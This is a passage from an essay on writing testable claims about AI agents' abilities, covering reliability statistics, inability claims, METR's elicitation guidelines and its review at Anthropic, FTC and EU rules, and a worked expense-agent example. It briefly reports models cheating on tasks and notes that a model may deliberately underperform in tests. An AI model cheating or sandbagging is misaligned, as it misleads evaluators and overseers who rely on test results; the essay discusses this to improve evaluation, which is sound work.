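| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how much harm results | It never pays more than the total on the receipts |

The researchers ran each task five times. They found that agents often coped well with real technical faults, such as a service that timed out, but could fail when somebody phrased the same request differently. Most agents also couldn't distinguish the tasks they would complete from those they would fail, so a company's agent that is supposed to pass difficult reports to an accountant may pass on the wrong ones.

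Accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness and predictability, but not safety. A developer who has shown that a new version is more accurate therefore can't assume it is also more reliable.

The researchers call their findings preliminary, and they used few benchmarks. Errors in one, the customer-service test τ-bench, made agents look overconfident, because an agent that is confident in a correct answer loses marks when the answer key is wrong. Predictability scores improved for almost every agent when the researchers used only checked tasks. All the models are at least a year old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

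Small error rates add up when an agent must succeed on every try. An agent with an independent 97% chance of success on each of five tries would succeed on all five only 86% of the time. A consistency score should therefore include the number of tries, just as a pass@k score includes *k*.

### Floors and ceilings

A developer can make a claim about a system's ceiling, which is the best it can do, or about its floor, which is what a user can count on. For a product like the expense agent, a claim about the floor is better, because a customer who pays a duplicate taxi fare doesn't benefit if the agent would have caught it on another run.

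The ceiling is more informative about progress in research. OpenAI reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous bound of 240. Mathematicians need such a proof only once and can check it, so the number of failed attempts doesn't affect the result.

People who study dangerous abilities also have good reason to measure whether an agent can succeed at least once in several attempts. An attacker who wants to reverse engineer a program can try four times and use whichever attempt works. For that attacker, Astra's score of 99.2% within four attempts on SRE-Bench is more relevant than its 88.0% on one. This holds only when failed attempts have little consequence for the attacker. If each failure alerts the defenders, the attacker may get only one try, and the single-attempt rate better measures the danger.

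So the right figure depends on whether someone can recognise a success and on the consequences of failures. A developer can publish both figures as long as it labels them. The claim becomes misleading when the developer measures a ceiling, for instance with the best effort level or the best of several tries, and presents it on the sales page as what customers will get.

### Claims that an agent cannot do something

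Claims about inability reverse the developer's incentive, because a low score now supports the claim. A developer can get a low score by testing badly, such as by using a clumsy harness, withholding tools or stopping after a few attempts. The early results on ARC-AGI-3 show that poor testing can mislead even when nobody intends it. In one of the games, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, so the claim "Sol cannot get past level one" would have seemed well supported. It was false, because Sol completed all six levels with the two changed settings.

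Suppose the expense agent's developer claims that the agent cannot forge a receipt that an accountant would accept. The developer runs 20 attempts, and all of them fail. An agent with a true success rate of 14% would still fail all 20 independent attempts about 5% of the time. A fraudster who used such an agent ten times would have a 78% chance of getting at least one usable forgery. If the agent failed because it refused, the test doesn't show whether it could have forged an acceptable receipt.

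METR, formerly ARC Evals, published an early set of guidelines for such tests in 2024. The aim is to measure what a model could do with a plausible amount of further improvement, not only what it does as supplied. METR recommends this because somebody may steal the model and retrain it, users may try many ways of prompting it, and a developer might have adjusted it to fail the particular tasks in the test.

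Under the guidelines, evaluators start by training the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best harness available. They then work on a set of practice tasks, study the failures and try to remove them. How they treat a failure depends on its cause:

- A *spurious* failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a refusal, a software fault or an answer submitted without checking. Evaluators fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success.
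- A *real* failure has no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. Evaluators try to reduce these on the practice tasks, but leave any that occur in the final test.
- A *tradeoff* has an easy fix for one kind of task that may cause trouble in another. An agent that checks every step, for example, may run out of budget. Evaluators may correct it during the final test, or work on it beforehand and then let the remaining failures stand.

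The evaluators keep practicing until they have dealt with every spurious failure and with either all the major types of failure or the five most important ones. After the final test on separate tasks, they explain each failure and state that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically.

These rules would be wrong for a sales claim, where a refusal to file an honest report counts as a failure. In a test for forgery, evaluators have to remove refusals before the result means anything. A developer who wants to use the same runs for both purposes has to rescore them.

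METR described its recommendations as partly informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them. Parts of the approach are still in use. In its later time-horizon tests, METR adjusts the harness on practice tasks before running the final ones. Anthropic deals with refusals by testing a "helpful-only" version of its model, which has no safeguards.

Even with better elicitation, a result can be hard to interpret. In a simulated influence campaign, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and the targets were simulated people. These reasons are sensible, but outsiders can hold a developer to a threshold only if the developer announced before the run whether a high score on that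 test would count as reaching it.

In the same system card, Anthropic also claims, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 cannot functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. The card's summary explains why this threshold matters but doesn't name an observation that would show the model had crossed it.

A model may also deliberately perform below its ability, which a record of failed attempts can't rule out.

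An inability claim should therefore state how hard the testers tried. The expense agent's developer could write that three engineers spent 80 hours improving the agent on practice tasks, and were allowed to retrain it and change its harness. The developer could add that the engineers then ran the agent 200 times on new tasks, at up to $50 a run, and that accountants accepted none of the forged receipts. The claim could end with a prediction that no other team with the same resources will succeed on more than 5% of runs.

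METR's guidelines suggest testing such a prediction by having another team try to raise the score. The two sides could agree that 20 or more accepted forgeries in 200 independent runs would refute the claim, since that would happen less than 1% of the time if the true rate were 5%. If the developer had written that the agent "cannot" forge a receipt, one accepted forgery would refute it.

A team that succeeds after 800 hours would not refute the narrower claim. But the developer would have to stop telling customers that the agent can't forge receipts, because the team's success is evidence that it can with ten times the effort.

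## Who can check a claim, and what follows if it is false

The expense agent's developer could publish its prediction about forged receipts and then refuse to let any other team use the agent. The prediction would be refutable in principle, because 20 accepted forgeries in 200 runs would count against it, but nobody outside the company could do the runs.

Nobody outside the companies can check many of the scores they publish. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about what the test contained or how it was vetted. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) lists it among several such scores.

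### What a checker needs

To refute a claim about an agent, an outsider needs seven things.

| Need | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The named version | The checker tests a different agent from the one in the claim |
| The harness and its settings | The developer can blame the way the checker connected the agent |
| The tasks, or a fresh sample of them | The developer can call the checker's reports untypical |
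| The grader | The two sides disagree about which reports are correct |
| The logs | The checker can't tell honest work from cheating, or the agent's mistakes from software faults |
| Money | The sample is too small to refute anything |
| Permission to publish | The checker knows the claim is false, but buyers don't |

The logs matter even when the score looks clear. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review exposed many cases of cheating. It also helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, a judgment that a list of failed tasks can't support.

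The number of reports a checker must grade to refute a false claim depends on how far the true success rate is below the claimed one. Suppose the developer claims a success rate of at least 90% and the true rate is 50%. Grading eight reports gives the checker a better than 80% chance of refuting the claim, with less than a 5% risk of rejecting it if it were true. If the true rate is 85%, the checker needs roughly 250 reports for similar odds. An accountant who takes half an hour per report would spend about 125 hours grading them.

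An agent's developer could use its licence to forbid customers to publish benchmark results without consent, as some database companies have long done.

### Versions that disappear

Customers usually reach a commercial agent over the internet, so the developer can change it without telling them. Suppose the developer claims in January that the agent files 90% of reports correctly, and a customer measures 70% in March. If the developer changed the agent in February, the customer's result doesn't refute the claim about January's version. The developer can leave the 90% figure on its website and truthfully say that nobody has disproved it.

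Once the developer switches off the old model, outsiders can no longer run the test. Even the developer may struggle to restore the old harness and the outside services the agent used. Downloadable models are an exception because anyone who keeps a copy can run it years later, but they still need the harness and the tasks.

A developer could keep its old claims testable by giving every version a fixed identifier, announcing each change, and letting testers use a version for as long as it quotes that version's score. This costs money, since old models take up hardware that new ones could use. A cheaper option would be to let the claim lapse when the version changes, so that the developer has to repeat the test or take the figure down. Customers can also save a few dozen reports and rerun them every week. A sudden change in the results suggests that the developer has altered something, but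 doesn't show what it altered.

### Registering a test in advance

Even a checker with full access can mislead people by choosing which results to publish. An agent with a true success rate of 85% has about a 10% chance of getting at least 90 reports right in a random sample of 100. If its developer commissions ten such tests, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will reach 90. The developer could then publish only that result.

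A public register makes selective reporting much harder. Before the first run, the checker deposits a plan with a third party, stating the agent's version, the sampling method, the success test, the number of runs and the result that would refute the claim. Readers can then look up which tests began but have no reported result. Leading medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials since 2005, partly because companies were leaving unfavourable trials unpublished.

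If the tasks have to stay secret, the checker can register a digest of the task file. An auditor who later sees the tasks can recompute the digest to confirm that nobody replaced the hard ones. Registration doesn't prevent a developer from practicing privately on the same tasks, so the checker should draw the sample after the developer has finalized the version to be tested.

### Public tasks, hidden tasks and audit trails

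Outsiders can check the most when a claim is based on public tasks, because anyone can rerun the tasks and look for mistakes, such as the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified. But developers may train on the answers, deliberately or not, and a rerun can be expensive. GPT-6 Astra's best result on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games cost $19,000 to produce.

Keeping test tasks hidden prevents developers from training their models on them. In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, researchers can contribute unpublished data and tasks, and developers can submit models for testing on them. Developers never see the test data. NIST scores every model by the same criteria and reports how it compares with its competitors.

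The programme starts with models that interpret images and video in quantum science, genomics and public safety. It won't be able to test claims about office work for some time. NIST warns that early results on so few tasks don't predict performance in general, and that publishing a result is not an endorsement.

Hidden tests have drawbacks too. Outsiders can't check the answer keys for errors, so they have to trust the organisation that keeps the tests. Participation in AITE is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can decline to take part. It is also hard to keep a test secret if it is run on a model on the developer's servers, because the developer could record the questions.

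Ganhotra proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a ranking would also publish how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what they did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. The ranking would include a second score for any cleaner subset of tasks. Ganhotra wants companies to apply the same standard to their internal benchmarks, and criticises OpenAI for announcing that many SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro tasks were faulty without releasing its verdict on each task.

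A reader with such a trail could judge how much of a score to believe without running anything. Producing the trail takes considerable work, as Scale AI's engineers found when they repaired SWE-Bench Pro. Publishing the hidden requirements also makes the tasks easier for later models. An audit of the benchmark doesn't show that the agent on the leaderboard is the same one customers can buy.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

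Some evidence is too sensitive for any public test. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company gives outside evaluators private access and has them publish their conclusions. METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is an example of this arrangement.

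The claim was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. The company's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) put the company below that threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

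The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the METR staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They also saw scores for unreleased models, but neither asked for nor received access to those models. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

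METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. METR compared how fast the scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate of improvement compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
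| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. METR's two possible explanations for the 1.4 are that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. All these figures concern well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how far they extend to other work.

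METR also questioned how the August report described the acceleration. It had read a private version that gave Anthropic's central estimate as just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was literally true of that number, but the evidence can't distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a reader could easily have imagined 1.3. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "below 2". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

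### What readers can verify and what they must trust

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of possible bottlenecks. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

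Readers can verify what the public August report said and test released models on public benchmarks, but they can't test the unreleased models, whose scores matter a great deal here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at the public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely. Readers have to trust METR for those models' scores and for the judgement that AI caused most of the speed-up, which is more trust than METR itself considers ideal.

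People disagree about how far to trust METR. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also points to METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which could disqualify an accountant from auditing a client. During the assessment, one member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work.

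METR's findings are some evidence of its independence. Its evaluators doubted Anthropic's August claim to be below the threshold, and METR (2026) had earlier found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. METR itself notes that it could later lose access to companies if it criticises redactions.

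The terms have varied between engagements. Anthropic could have vetoed an entire October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though it made no redactions. Under an arrangement announced that month, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions, but it can still require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The EconoTimes article also cites Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, who argues that repeatable tests matter as well as access.

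A developer could disclose more without revealing how it trains its models. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to publish the question behind a staff survey on productivity and to define its view of the speed-up precisely. The definition matters because "speed-up" can refer to how fast staff work or how fast the models improve. In polls on the company's internal chat, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as before.

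Five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, states that this model has not met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's expectations for its research. Outsiders can't observe an expectation, so to make the claim refutable, Anthropic would have to predict the rate of improvement it will reach on a named measure by a certain date.

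### Workado's 98%

In the United States, an advertiser needs evidence for a factual claim before making it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this rule and can act against a company that lacked adequate evidence when it made a claim, without having to prove the claim false.

The FTC applied the rule to Workado, a company that sold software for detecting AI-written text. Workado claimed that its detector was over 98% accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. According to the complaint, as set out in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the model behind the detector had learned to classify only academic writing, whereas Workado's customers submitted marketing text. In testing, it correctly classified about 53% of non-academic AI-written text.

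Because the claim was specific, a customer could have tested it on 20 AI-written marketing texts, agreeing beforehand that four or more mistakes would refute the 98% figure. A detector that was 98% accurate on such texts would fail this test less than once in 1,000 tries, and one that was 53% accurate would pass about three times in 1,000.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, forbids claims about how well the company's detectors work unless Workado has "competent and reliable evidence". Workado must keep its test protocols and data, its reasons for thinking the data suit the expected uses, and records of how it kept training and test data apart. It must also keep any evidence that contradicts its claims. These records would supply much of what a checker needs, but the public can't inspect them as the FTC can.

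Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, and one also wanted Workado to publish the detector's accuracy on its website. The FTC declined, saying the order already dealt with the conduct in the complaint. The order contains no fine or refund, and it doesn't settle how good the evidence must be. The law firm Crowell observes in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that standards of evidence for claims about AI performance are still developing.

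### What EU law requires in writing

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, whether or not they advertise them. Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, covering the tasks the model is meant to perform, its design and its training. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also document their evaluation methods, results and limits. The Act exempts some open-source models from some of these requirements.

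These duties do not require a falsifiable claim about an agent. They apply to the model, and the harness may come from another company. For models without systemic risk, the Act's lists of required contents do not include a success rate. Providers also do not have to publish either set of documents.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect or misleading information. Anthropic can turn down a request from METR, but it can't lawfully refuse the Commission access for an evaluation. Because the Commission must protect trade secrets, the public may again see a conclusion without all the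 evidence for it.

### Whether liability rewards vagueness

The FTC acted against Workado over a numerical claim. If Workado had promised only to "help you spot AI writing", the FTC's case would have been much weaker, and US law generally requires no evidence for vague boasts that reasonable customers wouldn't rely on. A lawyer might therefore advise an agent's developer to replace the 90% on its sales page with "handles expense reports".

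The outcome of the case supports this worry. The order required Workado to email its customers, and in that email the company said it had stopped making the 98% claim and hoped they would use the tool "as a guide to further improve your writing". No test could refute that description of the tool. Customers are better off without a false number, but they still don't know how accurate the detector is.

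Vague wording doesn't remove all legal risk. The order covers claims made "expressly or by implication", and California's case against Tesla rested partly on product names. Calling a detector with 53% accuracy "highly accurate" would probably be misleading too, but the regulator would then have to argue about what customers understood, which takes longer than comparing 53% with a claimed 98%.

Rules can instead require developers to make specific claims. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the AI Act requires the provider's instructions to state the accuracy a user can expect, how the provider measured it, and any known circumstances that could change it. Such a rule is harder to write for a general-purpose agent, because somebody has to decide which tasks the accuracy figure covers, and a developer who gets to choose will pick easy ones. The rule could require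 a figure for every use the developer advertises, measured on tasks that somebody else selects.

The FTC's proposed order, as the agency described it in May 2025, included a smaller requirement. Workado would have had to post a summary of its evidence within a day of making any claim about a detector's performance. The final order has no such provision, although one of its definitions still refers to the provision by title. Even under the proposed order, Workado could have avoided posting a summary by making no performance claims.

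## A worked example: one claim written in each form and tested

Companies describe real products in terms as loose as "our agent handles expense reports". *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) catalogues business agents, including one that reads receipts "to accurately create expense entries". The catalogue entry gives no success rate, conditions or test.

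Tarn is a fictional general-purpose agent whose developer wants to advertise that it handles expense reports. The developer could declare operating conditions, fill in a card or publish a benchmark score.

### Three short versions

The wordings, results and benchmark in this table are invented too.

| Form | The developer's wording | What would refute it | A salesperson's version |
|---|---|---|---|
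| Operating conditions | "Tarn files reports with up to 20 printed receipts in English. It passes all others to an accountant." | Tarn files a report with a handwritten receipt | "Tarn reliably files English reports" |
| Card entry | "Intended use: expense reports. Result: completed 47 of 50 hotel reports. Limitation: may misread handwriting." | Test records show fewer than 47 completed | "Tarn completes 94% of expense reports" |
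| Benchmark score | "Tarn 4.1 scores 88% on ExpenseBench." | A rerun with the same version and settings scores much lower | "Tarn gets 88% of expense reports right" |

The operating conditions don't include a success rate, so only the promise to pass on other reports is easy to refute. The card's result describes one past test. The benchmark score is the easiest to check, but it covers only the tasks in ExpenseBench.

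Results from a real test show that a true sentence can mislead. *Less Context, Better Agents* (Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani et al., 2026) tested GPT-5 on splitting 50 hotel bills into separate charges in Dynamics 365 Finance and Operations, Microsoft's accounting software. A bill counted as complete only when its full amount had been allocated. The paper tested four setups, with five runs of each.

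| Setup | Bills completed | Share of the money allocated | Bills with at least one charge entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers the agent's questions | 8.0% | 58.9% | 99.6% |
| A second model answers, and the agent keeps its full history | 71.0% | 92.0% | 100% |
| The same, but the agent keeps only its last five tool calls | 79.0% | 96.9% | 100% |
| The same, with a summary of earlier calls | 91.6% | 99.6% | 100% |

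A salesperson could truthfully say the worst setup "gets to work on 99.6% of hotel bills", although it finished only one in twelve. The best setup "allocates 99.6% of the money" but left about one bill in twelve unfinished. The agent received the charges as structured text, so these figures don't measure whether it can read a receipt.

A score on a broad benchmark may provide even less evidence about expenses. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 computer-use tasks, including one in which the agent must claim expenses for a conference trip. An agent submitted a report after almost 500 steps, but it made mistakes in the daily allowances and left out some images, so it scored 0.76 out of 1. The benchmark's partial-credit average includes that 0.76, while its count of completed tasks treats the attempt as a failure. A buyer who sees only the overall score can't tell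 how the agent did on the expense claim.

### The combined claim

Tarn's developer could instead combine the three forms: *Tarn 4.1 correctly files at least 90% of eligible expense reports, on the terms below.*

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| System version | Tarn 4.1 with harness build 212 and default settings |
| Task population | Reports that staff of the 40 companies on a published list submit while the claim is valid, with up to 20 expense items and with receipts in English as PDF, JPEG or PNG files |
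| Conditions | Dynamics 365 Finance and Operations, with permission to create reports and submit them for payment |
| Human role | None. Nobody answers questions or corrects entries, and a report that Tarn passes to an accountant is a failure |
| Success test | An accountant answers yes to all six questions on the checklist |
| Rate | At least 90%. If 84 or fewer of 100 randomly drawn reports succeed, the claim is false |
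| Budget | One attempt, at a cost of at most $3 |
| Date | Valid until 31 August 2027, or until the developer changes Tarn 4.1 |

The checklist has six questions:

1. Does every charge on the receipts appear exactly once?
2. Does each amount match the receipt?
3. Does each date match the receipt?
4. Is each charge in the category that company policy requires?
5. Did Tarn flag every charge above a policy limit?
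6. Did the report reach the right approver?

The questions follow rules that *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) sets for a benchmark of bookkeeping tasks. A grader must be able to answer each question without looking at the others. Each question must concern a single fact, cover only what the task asked for, and be about the result rather than the steps. The first question would catch an agent that skips the second of two hotel taxes on the same bill, a kind of mistake GPT-5 made in the Dynamics test.

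A language model would be a cheaper grader than an accountant, but small grading errors add up when a report has to pass every question. Benchek and colleagues found that their automated grader agreed with a majority of experts on 97.1% of criteria. It wrongly failed 21 of the 820 criteria that the experts had passed, or 2.6%. At that rate, if the mistakes were independent, it would fail about 14% of perfect reports on a six-question checklist. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would then appear to succeed on about 77% of reports, and the test would probably reject a true claim. The three experts were themselves unanimous on only 89.2% of the criteria, so two accountants should grade each of Tarn's reports separately, with a third to settle disagreements.

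The cost cap prevents the developer from testing an expensive configuration and selling a cheap one. In *APEX-Accounting*, Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria with a budget of $1 a task and 55.2% with $50. Muse Spark 1.1 gained only 4.7 points over the same range, so a buyer can't use one model's results to work out how a smaller budget would affect another.

The claim needs to state the harness version alongside the ban on human help. In the Dynamics test, a second model, GPT-4.1, played the user. If Tarn relies on a second model in this way, the developer has to include it in build 212 and count its cost towards the $3. The effect of having nobody to answer questions also depends on the model. Under that condition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 88.0% of the same hotel bills, whereas GPT-5 completed 8.0%.

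The claim expires because receipts change even if Tarn doesn't. Gaetano (2026) reports in *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* that AI has very quickly become the most common way to fake receipts, replacing templates from dubious websites. A rate measured on this winter's receipts may not hold for next autumn's.

### A test on 100 fresh reports

After the developer freezes version 4.1, the tester collects the eligible reports that the 40 companies submit over the next month and draws 100 at random. Tarn attempts each report once, and the accountants grade the results.

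If Tarn's true success rate is *p* and the reports are independent, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. The chance of exactly *s* successes is

C(100, s) × p^s × (1 − p)^(100 − s)

C(100, *s*) is the number of ways to choose which *s* of the 100 reports succeed. The rest of the formula is the chance that those reports succeed and the others fail. Summing the formula over every *s* from 0 to 84 gives the chance that the test rejects the claim. That chance is 4.0% when *p* is 0.9 and 87% when *p* is 0.8.

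The standard deviation of the count, which measures its typical spread, is the square root of 100 × p × (1 − p). An agent with a 90% success rate averages 90 successes with a standard deviation of 3, so 84 would be an unusually bad result. An agent with an 80% success rate averages 80 with a standard deviation of 4, so most of its results are 84 or below. Raising the limit to 85 would catch more bad agents but would reject an agent with a true 90% success rate 7.3% of the time.

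With 20 reports, the tester could reject the claim if 15 or fewer succeed, which would keep the risk of rejecting a true claim at about 4%. But this test would fail to reject the claim for most agents with an 80% success rate.

| True success rate | Chance of rejection with 100 reports (84 or fewer succeed) | Chance of rejection with 20 reports (15 or fewer succeed) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Under 0.1% | 0.3% |
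| 90% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| 85% | 43% | 17% |
| 80% | 87% | 37% |
| 70% | Over 99.9% | 76% |
| 60% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Twenty reports are still enough to identify a very poor agent, but they can't reliably distinguish an 80% success rate from a 90% one, whatever limit the tester sets. For example, a tester who rejected the claim at 16 or fewer successes would reject it for 59% of agents with an 80% rate, but also for 13% of those with a 90% rate.

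Engineers who inspect batches of goods call the risk of rejecting a good product the producer's risk, and the risk of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk* (Truett, 2013), a guide for US military testers, works through the same pair of rates, 90% and 80%. Keeping both risks to about 10% takes 86 trials with at most 12 failures, and keeping both to about 5% takes 139 trials with at most 19. Tarn's test has a producer's risk of 4% and a consumer's risk of 13%, which favours the developer. A buyer who dislikes this could pay for 39 more reports to bring both risks to about 5%.

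Passing the test doesn't prove that Tarn succeeds 90% of the time. An agent with a true rate of 85% would pass more often than not. The buyer could instead presume that the claim is false until the results show otherwise. Tarn would then need at least 96 successes in 100, which an agent with a true rate of 95% would achieve only 44% of the time. Truett criticises putting the burden of proof on the supplier in military tests without considering how often a good system would fail. The tester should publish the number of successes as well as the verdict, because a buyer may feel differently about 85 successes and 97.

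Each of the 100 reports also needs a grade. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examines a public leaderboard on which a general-purpose agent trailed an agent built for airline customer service by 13 points. The software recorded about half of the general agent's runs as failures without grading them, because the agent had ended those conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grading program. When Liu graded them by the benchmark's own rule, the overall gap disappeared. Tarn's tester should state how many of the 100 reports were graded, and decide beforehand what to do if the accounting system crashes halfway through one.

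### A separate claim about serious errors

Under the 90% claim, a wrong category and a double payment count equally as failures, so Tarn could pass the test with 12 failures that were all double payments. The developer therefore makes a second claim, on the same terms: *Tarn makes a serious error on at most 1% of eligible reports.* A serious error means requesting payment twice for one expense, requesting more than the receipts show, or sending a receipt outside the company.

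Suppose the tester finds no serious errors in 300 independent runs. If the true rate were *q*, the chance of this would be (1 − q)^300. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of runs, which also gives 1%. The runs must be on 300 different reports, because repeated runs of one report tend to end the same way. The success test supplies the first 100, so the tester needs 200 more.

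A single serious error in the 300 runs wouldn't refute the claim, since a true rate of 1% would produce three on average. Seven or more would refute it, because a true rate of 1% would produce that many only about 3% of the time. With one to six errors, the test would neither refute the claim nor support it at the 95% level. A true rate of 1% may still be too high for some buyers, since a company with 200 reports a month would have about two serious errors in that time. The tester would need about 3,000 runs without a serious error to bring the upper bound down to 0.1%.

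The upper bound on the error rate depends on how reliably the accountants detect errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to evidence about the side effects of treatments, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports no harmful events. If the accountants notice only half of Tarn's double payments, the upper bound after finding none in 300 runs is about 2%. The bound is also higher for smaller groups within the sample. Drug-safety specialists apply the same shortcut to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If only 60 of the 300 reports include a flight, the upper bound for those reports is about 5%.

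Ordinary reports may also contain too few of the situations in which serious errors happen. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 openly available models on everyday, office and technical tasks. In 310 runs, an action that changed the system's records got an unclear reply, so the agent couldn't tell whether the action had gone through. The agents checked before trying again in 63 of these runs, tried again before checking in 12, and did neither in 235. Trying again before checking can cause a double payment, and doing neither can leave the employee unpaid. The models were far from the strongest available, so the rates may not apply to a leading agent. But Tarn's tester could add 50 reports in which the accounting system gives an unclear reply, and publish those results separately.

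Forged receipts need a separate test for the same reason. If one report in 200 contains a forgery, the 300 reports will include only one or two.

### Stretching the combined claim

Suppose 91 of the 100 reports succeed and the developer publishes the claim. The sales team could try to stretch it in three ways. If only 82 had succeeded, they could also try a fourth.

| Attempt | What the sales team does | Part that contradicts it |
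|---|---|---|
| Widen the tasks | Writes "files 90% of invoices and expense reports" | Task population: it doesn't include invoices |
| Change the system | Leaves the figure on the website after releasing Tarn 4.2 | System version and date: the claim ended with version 4.1 |
| Loosen the success test | Writes "helps with 90% of reports" and counts those an accountant repaired | Success test and human role: a repaired report is a failure |
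| Add exceptions | Removes nine failed reports with faded receipts, which turns 82 out of 100 into 82 out of 91, or 90.1% | Task population and rate: the terms don't exclude faded receipts, and the rule counts all 100 reports |

Anyone can still write these sentences, but a buyer, competitor or regulator can use the terms to show that a sentence goes beyond the claim. This works only if the product page links to the terms.

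### What still gets through

The sample can be random and still unrepresentative, because the developer could fill its list of 40 companies with those whose staff submit tidy receipts. *APEX-Accounting* has the opposite bias, because its designers favored tasks on which three leading models had done badly. The top model met 56.4% of the criteria and would probably do better on typical bookkeeping. Someone other than the developer should choose the companies. A buyer can also try Tarn on 20 of its own reports and reject the claim for its own purposes if 15 or fewer succeed.

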